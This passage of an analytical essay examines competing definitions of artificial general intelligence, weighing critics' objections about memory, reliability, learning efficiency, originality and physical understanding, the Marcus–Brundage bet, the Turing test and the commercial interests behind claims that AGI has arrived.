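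Notes also seem better suited to facts than to skills. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel imagines saxophone lessons in which each student gets one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one, who has never played either. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the instructions become.

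The best reply is that people rely on notes too. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents count as his beliefs. If they are right, a model's files could count as part of its memory, as long as it consults them as readily and reliably as Otto consults his notebook.

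Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that notes are useful but much less so than fuller records, even in games that take people a few minutes. Neither result measures how well notes would work over months in a job.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a more direct solution, a small module that keeps adjusting some weights as the system gains experience. Their example is LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a correction to them. If W is a table of weights with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the new table is:

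W′ = W + BA

B has 10,000 rows and, say, 16 columns, while A has 16 rows and 10,000 columns. Multiplying them gives a full-sized correction, but the system has to learn and store 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million. Each user could have a separate correction, which would keep one user's information away from another's. Developers already use LoRA to adapt models to new tasks. It is much harder to decide, without supervision, which experiences a system should learn from and how to stop it from learning mistakes.

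Definitions based on a profile of abilities require lasting memory most explicitly, and GPT-5 would fail any of them because it scored zero for storing new memories. ARC Prize's definition implies the same requirement, since we wouldn't normally say someone had acquired a skill if they lost it overnight. So does Ben Goertzel's proposed test, in which a robot enrols at a university, attends classes like any other student and earns a degree. Under a definition based on work, a system needs only as much memory as the job requires, so one with good enough notes could qualify.

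### Are models like people with amnesia?

Some defenders of current systems reply that people with severe amnesia are still intelligent. The best-documented case is Henry Molaison. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing tissue from both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards he could hold a conversation but soon forgot that it had happened. *Loss of Recent Memory after Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports that when examined in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, but his IQ was 112, which is above average.

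Molaison's case is a good reason not to call a model unintelligent just because it can't remember yesterday, but a much weaker reason to call it AGI. Molaison depended on other people's care for the rest of his life, and he would have scored close to zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tasks. We can call him intelligent and still recognize that he had lost part of the normal human range of abilities, and most definitions of AGI require that range.

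Molaison also kept a kind of learning that a model with fixed weights lacks. When Brenda Milner had him trace a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, he got better over three days, although each day he had no memory of having practised. But a model can read hundreds of pages of notes in a few seconds at the start of each conversation, which no patient could do. If reading notes makes up for most of what is missing, the model's practical handicap may be much smaller than Molaison's.

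### Reliability

Marcus mainly complains that models make basic errors, especially when a task differs from those in their training. R&D World quotes his examples from a lecture in October 2025: systems that couldn't label the parts of an elephant, drew five hands when someone asked for three, and produced wiring diagrams that might kill anyone who followed them. Greg Brockman conceded earlier in 2026 that models still struggled with some very basic tasks. He expects AGI to be jagged too, meaning much better at some tasks than others, but good enough even at its weakest to do almost any intellectual task people do at a computer.

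Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that language models are inherently prone to error because mistakes accumulate with each token they write. If each token had a 0.1% chance of taking the answer off course and the model couldn't recover, a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 22,000 attempts. But current models often reach correct answers to hard problems after writing that much reasoning. They can notice a mistake and go back, so the assumption that they can't recover is wrong, at least for tasks where mistakes are easy to spot.

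The best-known measure of reliability over longer tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR has skilled people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. METR (May 2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, put that horizon at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model's 80% time horizon was about 3 hours.

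An employer would probably want a success rate above 80%. If we take the 50% horizon to be 16 hours and the 80% horizon to be 3 hours, b is about 0.83, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of less than 4 minutes. That figure is only an illustration, because it lies far outside the range where the curve is well measured, and at such high success rates a few faulty tasks could change it completely. Still, it explains how one person can say that a model handles two days' work while another finds that it can't be trusted with five minutes' work.

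METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the larger number is best read as a lower bound. Sixteen hours is how long a person would need to do the tasks, not how long the model can work by itself. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they weren't robust, and by early October it had apparently published none for Astra.

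The trend is clearer than the latest value. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) found that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months. If that continued, a 3-hour horizon would grow to a 40-hour working week in about 16 months. A case against AGI that rests on a particular horizon will probably need revising soon.

People make mistakes too, and METR's time horizons don't measure how often. METR bases a task's length on the time taken by people who complete it successfully, so a 50% success rate for a model doesn't mean that people succeed every time. A fair comparison would give the model and a qualified person the same tasks and record how often each failed and how serious the failures were.

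Reliability matters most for definitions based on work, because a system can hardly be called "highly autonomous" if someone has to check every result. Hendrycks and colleagues also give 4 of their 100 points for avoiding hallucinations. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't require reliability separately, but an agent that makes serious mistakes earns less reward.

### Economy of learning

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to consume the whole internet, or use vast computing power for even the simplest query, as current models do.

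The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much.

The difference nearly vanishes if we count what children see. In his talks LeCun multiplies the roughly 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake by the 2 million bytes a second that he estimates the optic nerves carry:

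16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, come to 6 × 10¹³ bytes, about half the child's visual total. Bytes are a crude measure, because one moment of vision is much like the next, while text is dense with information. Still, comparing only words makes children seem to learn from less data than they do. LeCun uses the calculation to argue that text alone is too limited a source, which is almost the opposite of Bach's complaint that models take in too much.

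Bach's standard is also higher than human level. He describes a system that is more compact than a person and has read far less, yet learns and reasons much better. A machine that learned only as efficiently as people do would meet ARC Prize's definition but not Bach's.

Only definitions based on learning require efficiency. Chen and colleagues reject that requirement because a slow learner can end up just as able as a fast one. Astra also needs little experience once it is in use, since it learned most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline. It may be best to treat wasteful training and quick learning in use as separate properties. Bach's objection applies to the training and to the computation used for each answer. Both affect the electricity bill, but neither shows that the finished system lacks an ability people have.

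### Originality

Goertzel told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster than he does and so lets him get more done. He thinks it lacks a creative spark.

Goertzel's report is useful because he has worked with Astra instead of judging it by benchmarks, but it is one expert's impression and it sets a high standard. He is a leading researcher in his field, and an assistant that could do everything he can would be more capable than nearly everyone. If he means only that Astra has done nothing beyond his own abilities in the work he gave it, Astra could still have human-level ability.

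The AGI Society lists an old proposal for testing originality, the Lovelace Test, devised by Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci. A machine passes if it produces something its designers can't explain from its design. The test made sense for programs whose authors wrote every rule. But nobody at OpenAI can fully trace a sentence from Astra back through its weights, so a dull sentence might pass the test as easily as a brilliant one.

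OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is much better evidence against the claim that AI only repeats what people already know. However, people chose the problem, and Goertzel may mean the ability to find a question worth asking. He could also reply that a different model produced the proof, and that Astra turned it into a form a computer can check.

Psychologists use more modest measures of creativity, and some appear in definitions of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues award points for listing many uses for a pencil, or several ways to get a reluctant child to go to school. GPT-5 got 4 of the 6 points for producing ideas and words fluently. No major definition requires the originality of a great scientist, which very few people have. If the spark Goertzel finds missing is something ordinary people show every week, critics need to name a task where those people show it and Astra doesn't.

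### The physical world

LeCun has the most sweeping objection. He told the Financial Times in May 2024 that language models don't understand the physical world, have no persistent memory, can't reason in any reasonable sense of the word and can't plan. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) reports that he still rejects the approach, calling it "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He favours systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next in the world.

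Some of the abilities on that list are no longer missing. Astra can work out the rules of a new game and plan a sequence of moves. Even Marcus, who has campaigned for explicit symbolic models for nearly a decade, called it vindicating in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra builds them for these small worlds. He says the key unknown is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

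LeCun's point about the physical world is stronger. He often says that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours because years of seeing and moving have already taught them how objects behave. Self-driving taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but their developers needed a vast amount of driving data, and the taxis can't do much else. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which AGI Society also lists, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, as most adults could. It must find the kitchen, recognise the coffee machine and cope with whatever is in the cupboards. A language model can at best describe these steps.

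Definitions of AGI differ on whether it needs a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. Morris and colleagues also count only non-physical tasks. OpenAI's charter leaves the question open, so someone who reads it literally could reasonably require robots.

People use their understanding of the physical world even when they only look at a picture, so it can be tested without a body. Hendrycks and colleagues ask which path a zip should follow to close a suitcase, and which of several flat shapes can't be folded into a cube. GPT-5 got none of the 2 points for this kind of visual reasoning, and its lack of hands can't explain the failure. Newer models may do better. A good score would answer part of LeCun's objection, but it wouldn't show that the model could handle a slippery cup.

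His claim that language models are the wrong path is also a prediction about how far a method can go. Even if that prediction is correct, we need tests to find out what a given system can do today.

### Ten tasks and a bet

At the end of 2024, Marcus specified in advance what would impress him, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks and wrote that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. They expected ordinary adults to be able to do four of the tasks and experts another two, while the other four push the limits of the most proficient humans. The grouping below assumes that they listed the tasks in that order.

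| Task | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions without inventing anything | Ordinary adults |
| Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without hallucinations | Ordinary adults |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve its puzzles | Ordinary adults |
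| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Experts |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Experts |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction | The most proficient humans |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | The most proficient humans |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | The most proficient humans |
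| Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can verify | The most proficient humans |

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human help. Developers may adapt a system to each task, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. The cost should be modest, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet wouldn't depend on advances in robot hardware. A panel of judges has broad discretion over the result.

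If AI manages eight tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If it doesn't, Brundage gives $20,000. At those odds, Brundage should accept only if he thinks the chance of eight successes is at least 91% (20 ÷ 22). In an early 2025 version of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%. The same page lists a 99% chance that AI will reliably answer questions about a novel before 2030, so the forecasters' doubts presumably concerned the harder tasks and the deadline.

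Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. On the day OpenAI released Astra, he wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Three days later he estimated that Astra might succeed at one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Marcus is a party to the bet, and the judges don't have to rule until after 2027.

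The video-game task and the proof task look closest to being met. Astra learned 55 unfamiliar games, but these were small grid games, whereas "almost any new video game" would include fast three-dimensional ones. Marcus and Brundage later proposed testing the proof task on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, using only theorems that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics. A system would have to succeed on all 20. OpenAI says Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof. That is an impressive single case, but the proof came from OpenAI's own system, and the task requires proofs from the published literature.

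The Navier–Stokes proof comes closest to succeeding at the discovery task, but it probably falls short. Even if the proof holds up under independent scrutiny, it hasn't yet changed how mathematicians think. It may also have cost too much. The 10,000 agents worked for up to 880,000 hours in total, and at that maximum each would have to cost less than about $1.14 an hour to stay within $1 million.

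At least five of the tasks include a condition about reliability, such as inventing no facts or leaving no bugs. Anyone can get a good legal brief from a model, for example, but a lawyer who files one needs to know that every case it cites exists. These conditions may explain why Marcus could say in September 2026 that none of the tasks had been met, even though models had been summarising novels and drafting briefs for years.

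### Do the tasks ask for too much?

Soon after the two men announced the bet, a reader objected that writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries would verge on superintelligence. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* makes the same objection to several of the tasks, and accuses Marcus of turning to the list after helping to develop another definition of AGI.

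The accusation about timing is unfair. Marcus and Brundage published the list in December 2024, drawing on essays Marcus had written in 2023 and 2024. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which Marcus co-authored, came out in October 2025. But Marcus now has two very different standards to choose from, since the definition is based on a well-educated adult and the list includes writing prize-winning screenplays, which such an adult doesn't do.

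The charge about difficulty is largely correct. A system that did all six of the tasks for ordinary adults and experts, and also formalised proofs, would need at least one achievement worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize to reach eight. Probably nobody has ever been able to do eight of these tasks. George Bernard Shaw won both a Nobel Prize and an Oscar, but his Nobel was for literature, and there is no sign that he could have formalised a proof. The obituary task is also harder than it looks, because a later amendment requires obituaries to match the length and quality of those in the New York Times.

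None of this makes it a bad bet. Marcus and Brundage wrote that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which is very plausible, but they didn't write that a system with fewer must lack it. Similarly, running a marathon in under three hours shows that a person is fit, but plenty of fit people can't do it. So when Marcus cites the list against Astra, only failures on the first four tasks count. If Astra can't follow a film or learn a new video game as well as an ordinary adult, that is a real gap under a human-level definition. Being unable to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay is not, because almost no one can write one.

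### No human passes every test either

The same reply works against many other items on critics' lists. People misremember, give up on long tasks and fail at trivial things. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many university students answer that the ball costs 10 cents, when it costs 5. If a machine made this mistake, critics might well cite it as proof that the machine didn't understand arithmetic. Walsh may find something that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, but someone who searched long enough could also find a simple question that Astra answers correctly and most adults get wrong.

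*My Bet*, an older post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a cycle in which critics point to a task that supposedly requires true intelligence, a larger model does it, and the critics move on to another task. This is a fair history of overconfident claims about what models could never do. But a critic who says that a particular model can't do something may be right about that model even if its successor can. Predictable progress on a missing ability is a reason to expect AGI later, but it doesn't show that AGI is already here.

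Critics can answer the charge of a double standard by explaining why a missing ability matters. One good reason is that nearly every adult has the ability, which is true of remembering last week but not of winning a Pulitzer. Another is that many other abilities depend on it. An accountant who gets the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong can still do the accounts, but one who retains nothing will never get better at the job.

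By both standards, the lack of lasting learning is the critics' strongest argument against current models, and they could test it. A company could give the same job to a new hire and to a model with access to its own notes, then compare how much each had improved between the first week and the end of the third month. If the model had improved as much as the person, it would be hard to see why its fixed weights should still count against it.

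## Why has no definition of AGI won agreement?

If a company ran that comparison and the model improved as much as the new hire, critics who rely on the lack of lasting learning would have to give up their argument. But LeCun could still require an understanding of the physical world, and anyone who uses the definition in OpenAI's charter could still ask whether the model outperforms people at most paid work. The definitions have not converged, even though AI systems have improved enormously since Goertzel and Legg settled on the name.

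### Is AGI an essentially contested concept?

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the name "essentially contested" to concepts, such as art and democracy, whose proper use people dispute endlessly even though nobody is confused. People use such a concept to express approval, and calling a painting art usually praises it. The concept has several parts, such as skill and originality in art, which people weigh differently. Each side claims the word for its own view while knowing that others use it differently.

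AGI has most of these features. Companies announce it as an achievement, its definitions mix knowledge, learning, memory and autonomy in different proportions, and both Brockman and Marcus think they are using the word properly. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, J. E. Aguilera Briones argues that AGI fits closely enough for us to expect that evidence about what systems can do won't end the dispute by itself. The paper leaves open whether AGI meets another of Gallie's conditions, that all the rivals recognise the same original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, denies that human intelligence is general at all.

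We can check how deep the dispute goes by imagining that nobody may use the term "AGI". Banning it would settle more than banning the word "democracy", which would settle very little because people who agree on every fact about a country's institutions can still disagree about how it should be governed. Brockman and Marcus could probably both accept that Astra learns small, unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do and that its weights don't change afterwards. They might still disagree about how reliable Astra is and about which abilities matter most. Tests can resolve the first disagreement but not the second, which is the only one of the kind Gallie had in mind.

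People can also agree on a working definition of a contested concept. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) cites the view that privacy is essentially contested, and that this is useful because the concept can adapt to new technology. Legislators still write privacy laws. Astronomers disagreed about what a planet is, and settled the matter in 2006 by voting for a definition that excluded Pluto. Nobody has the authority to hold such a vote on AGI, which may be as good an explanation for the lack of agreement as anything in the concept itself.

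### What a usable definition would need

Aguilera Briones proposes five criteria for judging definitions of AGI:

- **Test:** competent people could agree on whether a system had passed.
- **Breadth:** the definition requires ability in a range of fields fixed in advance, or in conditions the system wasn't prepared for.
- **Autonomy:** the definition specifies whether a system must act on its own. Either answer is acceptable, but silence isn't.
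- **Comparison:** the definition specifies which people, or what other standard, the system has to match.
- **Stability:** the threshold is fixed before the results come in, and old results still make sense after a revision.

Aguilera Briones then grades five kinds of definition:

| Kind of definition | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating humans at a chosen set of tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
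| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Skill-acquisition efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

No definition fully meets every criterion, and none does well on stability. Chollet's falls short on stability because results on ARC-AGI-1 aren't comparable with results on ARC-AGI-2.

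The framework also shows how one phrase can refer to two standards. Aguilera Briones considers the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. This could be true if AGI means beating that adult at a chosen set of tasks. It fails under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses the same adult but requires a match on all ten abilities. The claim also failed under Chollet's definition, but that judgment was based on the best entry in a 2025 competition, which solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Astra's results are far better evidence for the claim.

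One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the grades, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has checked whether other graders would agree. At least one grade looks generous, since Hendrycks and colleagues get a "high" for their test even though they expect different evaluators to give different scores.

The criteria also rest on the assumption that a definition is meant to settle public claims. Aguilera Briones notes that someone who wants early warning of danger should tolerate false alarms, but a court enforcing a contract should not, and that researchers who only need a common vocabulary can accept a vague definition. So some of the disagreement about AGI arises simply because people need the definition for different purposes.

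### Does generality depend on the choice of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, claims to prove that no system can be AGI in an absolute sense. In this framework, an agent is AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution that gives the weight of each task, a scoring rule, and a budget of time, computing and other resources. The agent has to meet nine conditions, including learning within a task, coping with small changes and judging its own confidence. The condition for breadth is:

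P(score on a random task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the pass mark and δ is the share of tasks the agent may fail.

Suppose a system passes 98% of office tasks and 40% of household tasks, and δ is 10%. If office work makes up 95% of the distribution, the system passes 95.1% of tasks and counts as broad. If the two kinds of task have equal weight, the same system passes 69% and doesn't count as broad.

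Majumdar's first theorem is that the verdict can depend on the distribution in this way. The proof compares two extreme distributions, one containing only a task the agent does well and the other only a task it does badly. But nobody would call a system general because of a single task, so the proof doesn't show that the verdict changes between any two sensible distributions.

The second result is that AGI is fragile. Majumdar says that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can destroy it, but the proof requires moving more than δ of the weight onto a task the agent fails, which makes the agent no longer broad. The office system above already fails 4.9% of its tasks, so moving about 5.4% of the weight would be enough. A tiny change would matter only to a system that was already close to the limit.

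Another theorem limits how far an agent's average score on n practice tasks can differ, in expectation, from its average on new tasks from the same distribution:

expected difference ≤ √(2I ÷ n)

The term I measures how much information the trained agent carries about the tasks it practised on. The bound limits how misleading the practice scores can be, although Majumdar presents it as a limit on transfer between tasks. It doesn't cover tasks from a different distribution.

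The last main result applies Rice's theorem from computer science, which implies, for example, that no program can determine for every possible program whether it will ever print the word "hello". Majumdar concludes that no procedure can correctly determine for every possible agent, from its description, whether it is AGI. Researchers can still test a particular system, just as programmers can run a particular program and see what it prints. The theorem also seems not to apply to a finite list of tasks with a time limit, because an examiner could run each agent on every task.

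So these results don't imply that AGI is impossible, or that one choice of tasks is as good as another. Majumdar calls forecasts of AGI "category errors" if they don't specify a distribution, but forecasters can specify one, and the surveys about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than workers come fairly close. The theorems also apply to people, since everyone fails at something. If we still call people generally intelligent, failing at some tasks shouldn't disqualify a machine.

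Majumdar is right that a claim about AGI needs to specify its tasks. But people still have to decide whether those tasks include household work and how much it should count, because no theorem can answer either question.

### The AI effect

Critics and supporters also accuse each other of changing the criteria. The historian Pamela McCorduck observed that once a machine solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks noticed that people tend to call a system just computation once they understand how it works. This habit is known as the AI effect.

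Chess is the standard example of a criterion for intelligence that people dropped after a machine met it. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Deep Blue later beat Kasparov by examining around 200 million positions a second, but it couldn't do anything else. People who had expected a chess champion to be intelligent in other ways learned that they were wrong, so they had a good reason to drop chess as a criterion.

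Researchers had similar expectations of "AI-complete" problems, such as translation and understanding images, which seemed to require everything a mind can do. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen". Translating it requires knowing that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen, and he thought it unrealistic to give a machine all such knowledge. Language models now handle sentences like this routinely.

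No one has proved that any problem is "AI-complete", as complexity theorists have done for their own complete problems, so the label has always been a conjecture. Programs that translated well and did nothing else were evidence against it. Language models are slight evidence for it, because the training that made them good at translation also made them good at many other tasks.

### What the Turing test measured

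The most famous criterion is the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that recruits people for studies. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median of eight messages.

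The researchers tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They also told some models to adopt the persona of a quiet 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human.

| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
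| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, meaning that they judge the system to be the person at a rate not significantly below 50%. Both models passed in both groups when given the persona, but only among the Prolific workers without it. Turing predicted that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, which is an easier standard to meet. GPT-4.5 met it overall even without the persona.

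The persona matters because it didn't make the model more intelligent. Under it, the model was even supposed to lack "expansive world knowledge" and not pretend otherwise. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they picked a witness as the human because it didn't know something, they were unusually likely to be right. So a model that knows about nearly every field has to hide that knowledge to pass, which makes the Turing test a strange criterion for anyone who thinks broad knowledge amounts to AGI.

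Jones and Bergen reply that the model can't have won by simple tricks alone, because in every game it had to seem more human than a real person. This is only partly convincing, because an interrogator who judges by typos and slang will choose the witness whose typos and slang are more convincing, even if the other witness is a real person. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence.

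### Moving the goalposts or learning from the result?

Objections to the Turing test long predate any machine passing it, though some people who dismiss the test now may be doing so because a machine has passed. Critics argued in the 1960s that human judges are too easily fooled, and in 1981 Ned Block objected with the example of a machine full of stored conversations. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) already noted the test's known limitations as a measure of intelligence, when interrogators still took GPT-4 for a person less often than they did real people (49.7% of games against 66%).

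Critics can be right to reject a test even if they object only after a machine has passed it, provided the machine can't do the other things that passing was supposed to indicate. Chess was a poor measure because Deep Blue could win without being able to do those things. If a machine passes a test and can do them, critics who still reject the test are unfairly changing the standard. By this reasoning, critics are entitled to drop the Turing test, but they would be wrong to dismiss everything language models can do as they dismissed Deep Blue's chess, because these models can also write software and prove theorems.

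The criteria have also become easier in some ways. Many definitions of AGI now leave out physical work, which Minsky expected of his machine in 1970. The AI effect can't explain that change, because robots were still bad at physical work when people dropped the requirement.

### Who gains from which definition?

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe AI companies' definitions of AGI as political instruments. OpenAI's charter focuses on paid work, while Google DeepMind compares AI with people at "most cognitive tasks". Fletcher and Khan argue that each company's wording influences what observers measure and which weaknesses the company can leave for later. This is plausible, but they don't show that any company chose its wording to have that influence.

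The clearest evidence of vested interest comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which he claimed that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had a licence that excluded AGI at the time, so it could have lost access to those models if a court had agreed with him. Musk also owned xAI, a competitor of OpenAI.

Aguilera Briones points out that claiming to have reached AGI can help a company raise money, while claiming that AGI is still far off can help the same company avoid regulation. Investors' interests also differ. Someone about to sell shares in an AI company would welcome an announcement of AGI, but Microsoft had good reason not to want one while its licence depended on whether AGI had been announced.

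Critics have interests too. Marcus has made a public bet and has a reputation to protect. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that the field should turn to systems that build models of the world, an approach LeCun has long recommended. Aguilera Briones admits that wide use of the framework would help its author's career.

Having something to gain from a definition doesn't make it wrong. Musk could have been right about GPT-4 even though he stood to benefit. But such an interest is a reason to check whether someone keeps the same definition when it becomes inconvenient, and to prefer that someone else judges whether a system meets it. Interest also can't explain every claim. When Brockman claimed AGI, OpenAI no longer had a contractual reason to do so, though it still had a product to sell.

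Commercial interest didn't create the disagreement, since researchers already disagreed before much money was at stake. By 2007, Legg and Hutter had collected about 70 definitions of intelligence. Commercial interest probably does make the disagreement more intense and harder to settle.

Aguilera Briones worries about governments that adopt a definition of AGI they had no part in writing and can't revise. The 19 countries in an index of AI in Latin America produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global investment in AI. They have little influence over the companies and benchmark designers that set the thresholds for AGI.

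### Would another term work better?

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" because, as he wrote in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, "AGI" is imprecise and carries a lot of science-fiction baggage. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. This is clearer than most definitions of AGI, but it sets a much higher standard. A system as able as an ordinary adult would fall far short of it, yet many people would call that system AGI, so we would still need a name for it.

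"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Ben Mann, another co-founder of Anthropic, ties the term to an "Economic Turing Test", as Fletcher and Khan report. An agent passes for a job if an employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. AI is transformative once agents can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by money. Mann thus specifies two things the charter leaves open, how much work counts as "most" and how to weight it. But the term is about consequences, so a narrow system that made energy almost free might be transformative without being general.

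Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which can "learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do" and also do useful things we can't. They argue that human generality is an illusion. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who seems brilliant at chess only because other people are so bad at it, and who loses easily to an ordinary computer. According to the paper, Hassabis and Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

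They are right about the fraction, but "general" rarely means "universal"; a general hospital, for example, doesn't treat every disease. They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. Most of those problems have no pattern to learn, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single system that is good at everything people care about.

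Their own term also does not clearly meet the standards they set for others, that a definition should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They criticize the definition in OpenAI's charter because evaluators would need an ever-growing set of tasks, but "anything important" is at least as open-ended. They propose measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which helps, but someone still has to choose the tasks, and people disagree about what is important for the same reasons that they disagree about AGI.

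### Should researchers stop aiming for AGI?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal and to pursue many specific goals instead, chosen with more input from other disciplines and from the people AI affects. Their best argument is that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people can support "building AGI" without noticing that they want different things. They also argue that a vague goal encourages bad science, since almost any result can look like progress if nobody has said what would count as failure.

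Many of the problems Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe don't depend on the term "AGI". Researchers chase benchmark records in fields where nobody mentions AGI, and a few companies would still own most of the computing power if they called their goal something else. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claim only that talk of AGI makes these problems worse, which is believable but hard to measure. They also consider keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better. They concede that Morris and colleagues' levels arguably avoid the illusion of consensus, and that they can't rule out other good attempts.

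People can give up AGI as a goal and still use the word. Doctors have no single measure of health, but they still use the word "health" to group related questions. "AGI" likewise groups Legg and Hutter's equation, Chollet's puzzles and surveys about automation, which are all attempts to say when a machine's abilities are as general as a person's. If a new word replaced it, people would still ask that question, the same companies would adopt the word, and the same arguments would follow.

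A shared word is most harmful when someone uses it without defining it. If Brockman had said that Astra outperforms people at most computer work, weighted by wages, Marcus could have answered by naming the well-paid jobs it can't do.

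## Could anyone say when AGI arrived, even looking back?

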